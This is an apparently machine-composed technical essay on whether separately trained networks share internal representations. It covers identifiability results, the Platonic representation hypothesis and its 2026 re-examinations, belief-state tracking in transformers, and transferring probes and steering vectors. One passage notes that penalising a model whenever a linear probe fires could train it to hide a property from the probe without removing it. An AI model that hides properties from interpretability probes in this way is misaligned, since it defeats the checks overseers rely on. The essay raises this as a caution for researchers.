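Researchers in several programmes claim that separately trained models arrive at the same internal representations, up to some stated transformation. The results on nearly equal outputs affect such a universality claim only if it depends on inferring similar representations from similar outputs or a low loss. Three well-known claims rely on that inference to different degrees.

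### Does a low loss make features linear?

Identifiability may explain why linear probes can detect many properties in many different networks. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) argues that ordinary classification training recovers the hidden variables behind the data, up to a linear map. Every network trained on the same kind of data would then represent those variables linearly.

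The linear identifiability theorem relates two models to each other, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. This claim instead relates a model to the process that generated its data, which they call structural identifiability.

Reizinger and colleagues assume that each class c has a vector v_c of length 1. Each input in class c starts as a hidden vector z, also of length 1, drawn with a probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). A larger κ makes the hidden vectors cluster more tightly around v_c. A one-to-one function then turns z into the input x, such as an image. They prove that if a network reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss at predicting c from x, its embedding is a linear function of z.

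Bayes' rule shows why. If the classes are equally common, the true probability of class c is

p(c | x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_b·z), where the sum runs over all classes b.

This is the softmax formula with z as the embedding and κv_c as the unembeddings, so the data process is a member of the model family. If the class vectors are varied enough, a network that matches the data process exactly must be linearly equivalent to it.

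The theorem requires an exact match, and training only gets close to one. How much the gap matters depends on κ. When κ is small, many inputs fall between classes, and a network that put the wrong classes next to each other would predict those inputs poorly. When κ is large, almost every input clearly belongs to one class, and the loss hardly depends on how the network arranges the other classes.

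The simulations fit this account. With 100 classes and a five-dimensional z, a linear function of the embedding explained 99.7% of the variance in z at κ = 5 and κ = 10, but only 65.5% at κ = 50. A linear map that recovered only the centre of each class would have explained about 92% at κ = 50. So even the networks' arrangement of the classes was not linearly related to the true one. Reizinger and colleagues suggest a different cause, related to how strongly the samples in a cluster overlap. Each network also had only 1,000 training samples, which could have contributed. The explained variance also fell from 99.8% when z had five dimensions to 82.1% when it had twenty.

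The experiments on images support linear features but not this explanation of them. A convolutional network learned to classify objects by shape on Shapes 3D, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. A linear readout of its embedding predicted the objects' size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. But the dataset has only four shapes, so the outputs determine at most three of the embedding's 512 dimensions, and a network can classify shapes perfectly without recording size. Something other than the loss must have preserved the size information, perhaps the architecture.

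Linear classifiers could predict most human-annotated factors of real photographs better than chance from the features of two ImageNet networks. They could also predict some factors, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, from the features of an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that these factors are probably not the true hidden variables.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

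Huh and colleagues propose more broadly that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities, such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike in which images they represented as nearest neighbours. The researchers also compared language models' representations of 1,024 captions with vision models' representations of the matching pictures. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

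One of their arguments infers similar representations from similar outputs. They cite a 2018 result by Balestriero and Baraniuk as showing that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations, and conclude that models should become more alike as they improve. The five-label circle shows that similar outputs don't always come with similar activations if KL divergence is the measure of similar outputs.

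But the hypothesis does not depend on that argument alone. Huh and colleagues themselves say that networks can compute the same mapping on their training data and still have distinct internal representations. They give three other reasons to expect convergence, and the near-equality results affect each differently:

- **More tasks leave fewer solutions.** This fits the theory well. An input with two plausible labels makes some arrangements of the labels costly, and more varied data should contain more such inputs.
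- **Larger models come closer to the optimum.** This has the same gap as the argument from outputs, because a model can approach the lowest possible loss without its representation approaching the optimal one.
- **Networks prefer simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly.** This is a claim about training, which theorems about outputs neither support nor contradict.

The researchers also analyse an idealised contrastive learner, a model trained to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. At its optimum, the inner product of two embeddings is the logarithm of how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict, plus a constant. Because a single function embeds both observations, two such learners of the same width can differ only by a rotation or reflection. This is a stronger conclusion than linear equivalence, but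 it again assumes an exact optimum. Nearly optimal learners could still differ on pairs that almost never occur together, because the logarithm for those pairs is a large negative number whose exact value hardly affects the loss. The analysis also assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world, which is not true of captions and pictures.

The theory does not cover the cross-modal evidence, which we have to judge separately. A language model and a vision model have no labels in common, so we cannot compute a KL divergence or a logit distance between them. Nearest-neighbour agreement is also a different property from linear equivalence.

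### How well has the cross-modal evidence held up?

Several groups re-examined it in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One cause is width. Suppose we compare two unrelated sets of n vectors, with d and d′ dimensions, that vary equally in all directions. Their linear CKA is then about

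√(d d′ / ((n + d)(n + d′))).

With 1,024 samples and a 768-dimensional vision model, this is about 0.46 for a language model with 1,024 dimensions and 0.62 for one with 8,192. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than others, so the effect on them is probably smaller. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score is more likely to arise by chance.

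To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis many times with the pairing of captions and pictures shuffled, and counted only similarity above nearly all the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, this lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry, and described this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

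Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement on neighbours. Among 1,024 samples, an input's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because nothing closer is available. With more samples to choose from, each model finds closer neighbours, but the two models choose different ones:

| Neighbours compared | Agreement among 1,024 samples | Agreement among 15 million samples |
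|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Agreement stayed stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of its size. The modalities therefore share broad categories but not fine detail. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) cautions that changing the number of samples or neighbours also changes how fine a structure the score measures, so the scores are hard to compare directly.

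Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend extends to newer language models. The trend did not hold on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than their average agreement would have. It partly continued on two benchmarks closer to next-token prediction.

Another dispute is whether models converge on the distances between inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large-scale counterpart to neighbour lists. For each model, the method joins all the inputs into one network using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counts the links two models share. This score also rose with model ability, so convergence is not limited to close neighbours. When shared links also had to match in length, the scores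 fell and the trend with ability weakened.

At one of the stricter settings, less than 6% of the original agreement remained. But that setting is very demanding, because a 5% difference in length cuts a link's weight by more than 99%. The weakening of the trend is better evidence, since a strict measure lowers every score but doesn't necessarily remove the difference between weaker and stronger models.

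Agreement also depends on the inputs. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), language and vision models were up to twice as similar on pictures that different vision models represented alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that similarity reflects the test data as well as the models, and that researchers do not agree on what the shared representation would be. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even perfect agreement would not show that the shared structure describes reality, because models could agree on a spurious correlation.

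### Must a good predictor track hidden states?

The third claim, about what prediction requires, comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that a transformer trained to predict the next token learns to track the hidden state of the process that produces the text. The residual stream is the running vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to.

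Their data come from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can hold a belief state η, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. Let T_x be the matrix that gives the probability of each move between states while emitting token x. After seeing x, the best new belief is ηT_x divided by the sum of its entries. That sum is also the probability the observer should have given to x.

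Different beliefs can imply the same next-token probabilities. One of the paper's examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts with no information and sees "01" knows that the next token is random and the one after it is 0. After seeing "10", the observer cannot tell whether the 0 was the random bit. The next token is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time.

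Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal, and a linear projection of the final residual stream reproduced this fractal closely. A second process had 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented these beliefs well, but all the layers combined did. Distances between the represented beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

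Even exactly optimal prediction would not guarantee these results. The mathematical argument applies to recurrent networks, which store all their information about the past in one state. If such a network predicts as well as possible, that state must contain all the information that matters for the future. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it may not need to carry the information forward. Shai and colleagues say the implication is much less obvious for transformers and treat it as a hypothesis. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-state task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

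The identifiability theorem does not fill this gap. In the final layer, the outputs determine only the log-ratios between next-token probabilities, which is two numbers for a three-token vocabulary. The probabilities are a linear function of the belief but their logarithms are not, so a final layer that only had to produce the right logits could represent the beliefs along curves.

Nearly optimal prediction guarantees even less about a model's representations. Suppose a text begins with a random bit, followed by random tokens. About once in every thousand tokens a marker appears, and the token after it repeats the bit. An optimal recurrent network must store the bit throughout. A recurrent network that didn't store it would incur an extra loss of log 2 (0.69 nats) after each marker, or only about 0.0007 nats per token on average. A transformer could predict optimally without representing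 the bit anywhere between the start and a marker, by looking it up when it reached the marker.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that real language models are not optimal and leave the effect of near-optimality to future work. In their experiments, the beliefs became easier to read from the network as its loss fell, which suggests that training favours representing these beliefs for small processes. But the processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold only a compressed version of it. Which parts it keeps would presumably depend on how much each part reduces the loss.

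### From worst cases to typical cases

Defenders of universality can reply that the counterexamples are worst cases and that trained models usually learn similar representations. There is good evidence for such similarity within one modality. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models rank the distances between captions of pictures from the same class, and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. Pairs of models from the same modality also had neighbour scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections where cross-modal agreement fell almost to zero.

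This is strong evidence against expecting trained language models to resemble the rearranged circle. However, it comes from measuring the representations directly, not from inferring them from a low loss. The models measured also have a lot in common. Huh and colleagues note that researchers' shared preferences and available hardware push models towards similar designs. The high correlations may therefore reflect how developers currently build language models more than what accurate prediction requires.

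An empirical pattern like this is useful as long as a new pair of models resembles those researchers have measured. Distillation shows that the pattern can fail, since students trained on KL divergence often had representations quite unlike their teachers'. The worst case also matters more when training pushes a model towards it. For example, if a developer penalised a model whenever a linear probe detected some property, training could stop the probe from detecting the property without removing it from the model. Keeping the KL divergence from the original model small might not prevent this.

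A related reply is that training is biased towards particular solutions. Nielsen and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the biases of larger networks may promote similar representations. But a general preference for simplicity, such as weight decay, can't favor one of the two five-label circles over the other. Similarities in the data can, but then the data are part of the explanation, and researchers would have to show that they determine the arrangement well enough in each case.

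A small KL divergence may also guarantee some weaker kind of similarity. An obvious candidate is nearest-neighbour agreement, which is more robust than mCCA in one respect. Suppose each of the five labels on the circle has 200 inputs in a tight cluster. If the second model moves whole clusters, every input keeps its ten nearest neighbours, so the neighbour score is 1 while mCCA is about 0.

However, the second model could also shuffle the inputs within each cluster. The KL divergence would remain tiny, but the neighbour score would fall to about 10/199, or 0.05. Even the broad grouping is not guaranteed in general, because a low loss requires each embedding to be on the correct side of certain boundaries, but not to be close to other embeddings with the same label.

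A small KL divergence guarantees similar probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between two models' probabilities on an input add up to at most √(2 KL), which is 0.1 for a divergence of 0.005 nats. Any measure that compares inputs through their predicted probabilities is therefore robust. For example, the inner product of two inputs' probability vectors can differ between the models by at most 0.2 at that divergence. But such measures depend only on the outputs, so they give no new information about the internals. Linear probes for a model's own confident predictions are also robust, because the logits already provide them.

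The theory also can't refute universality, because the results of Nielsen and colleagues cover only the last layer of models with the same labels. Many universality studies compare middle layers, or models with different tokenizers, and look for the best match among all layers. Two models could differ in their last layer and agree closely in an earlier one.

### Reusing probes and steering directions

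Interpretability researchers would like to find a direction in one model and use it in another. One example is a steering vector, which they add to a representation to change the model's behaviour. If two models are linearly equivalent, with f(x) = A f′(x), probes and steering vectors carry over but need different conversions. A probe with weights w for f becomes Aᵀw for f′, while a steering vector v becomes A⁻¹v, because Af′(x) + v = A(f′(x) + A⁻¹v).

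The two conversions agree for every direction only if A is a rotation or reflection. In the earlier example, where A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the direction (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) as a probe but stays (1, 0) as a steering vector. So researchers who use one direction both to detect and to control a property would need two different directions in the second model.

When the outputs are only nearly equal, probes can transfer between the models while steering vectors don't. In the eight-label example, every probe works on both models, but the unembeddings at 180 and 270 degrees are swapped. If an input's embedding has length 1 and points to 0 degrees, adding a steering vector of length 4 that points to 270 degrees makes the first model give its label at 270 degrees a probability of about 98%. The same steering vector makes the second model give that probability to the other swapped label.

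Neither label was likely before steering, so the difference barely showed in the models' ordinary outputs. Steering moves a model into states that normal inputs rarely produce, so similar outputs on normal inputs are weak evidence that two models will behave similarly in those states. Researchers should therefore test a transferred steering direction by measuring its effects, even if a probe along the same direction works.

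To transfer a probe, researchers can run both models on the same inputs, fit a linear map between the representations, and measure its error on new inputs. They need many more inputs than dimensions. Shuffling the pairs, as Gröger and colleagues do, shows how good a fit could arise by chance. The decisive test is to check that the converted probe still detects the property on labelled examples in the second model, because the property may lie in a weak direction that has little effect on the average fit. The same procedure works for middle layers, where the theory gives no formula for the map.

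Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Huh and colleagues describe how Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) connected the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. The test succeeds if the combined network performs well.

Stitching can detect differences that KL divergence misses. If we feed one model's embeddings on the five-label circle through a linear map into the other model's unembeddings, the stitched model can get at most three labels right, although each original model gets all five. This is because an invertible linear map can only preserve or reverse the order of directions around a circle, and no four of the five labels have matching orders in the two models. Successful stitching shows only that the second network can use the first one's representation for the task, and other properties of the two representations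 may still differ.

Matching losses or benchmark scores are weaker evidence of similar representations than matching outputs, since two models can have the same loss and make different predictions. Koepke and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match. If a developer retrains, compresses or distils a model and its scores stay the same, a probe that worked on the old version may not work on the new one, so the developer has to check it again on the new model's representations.
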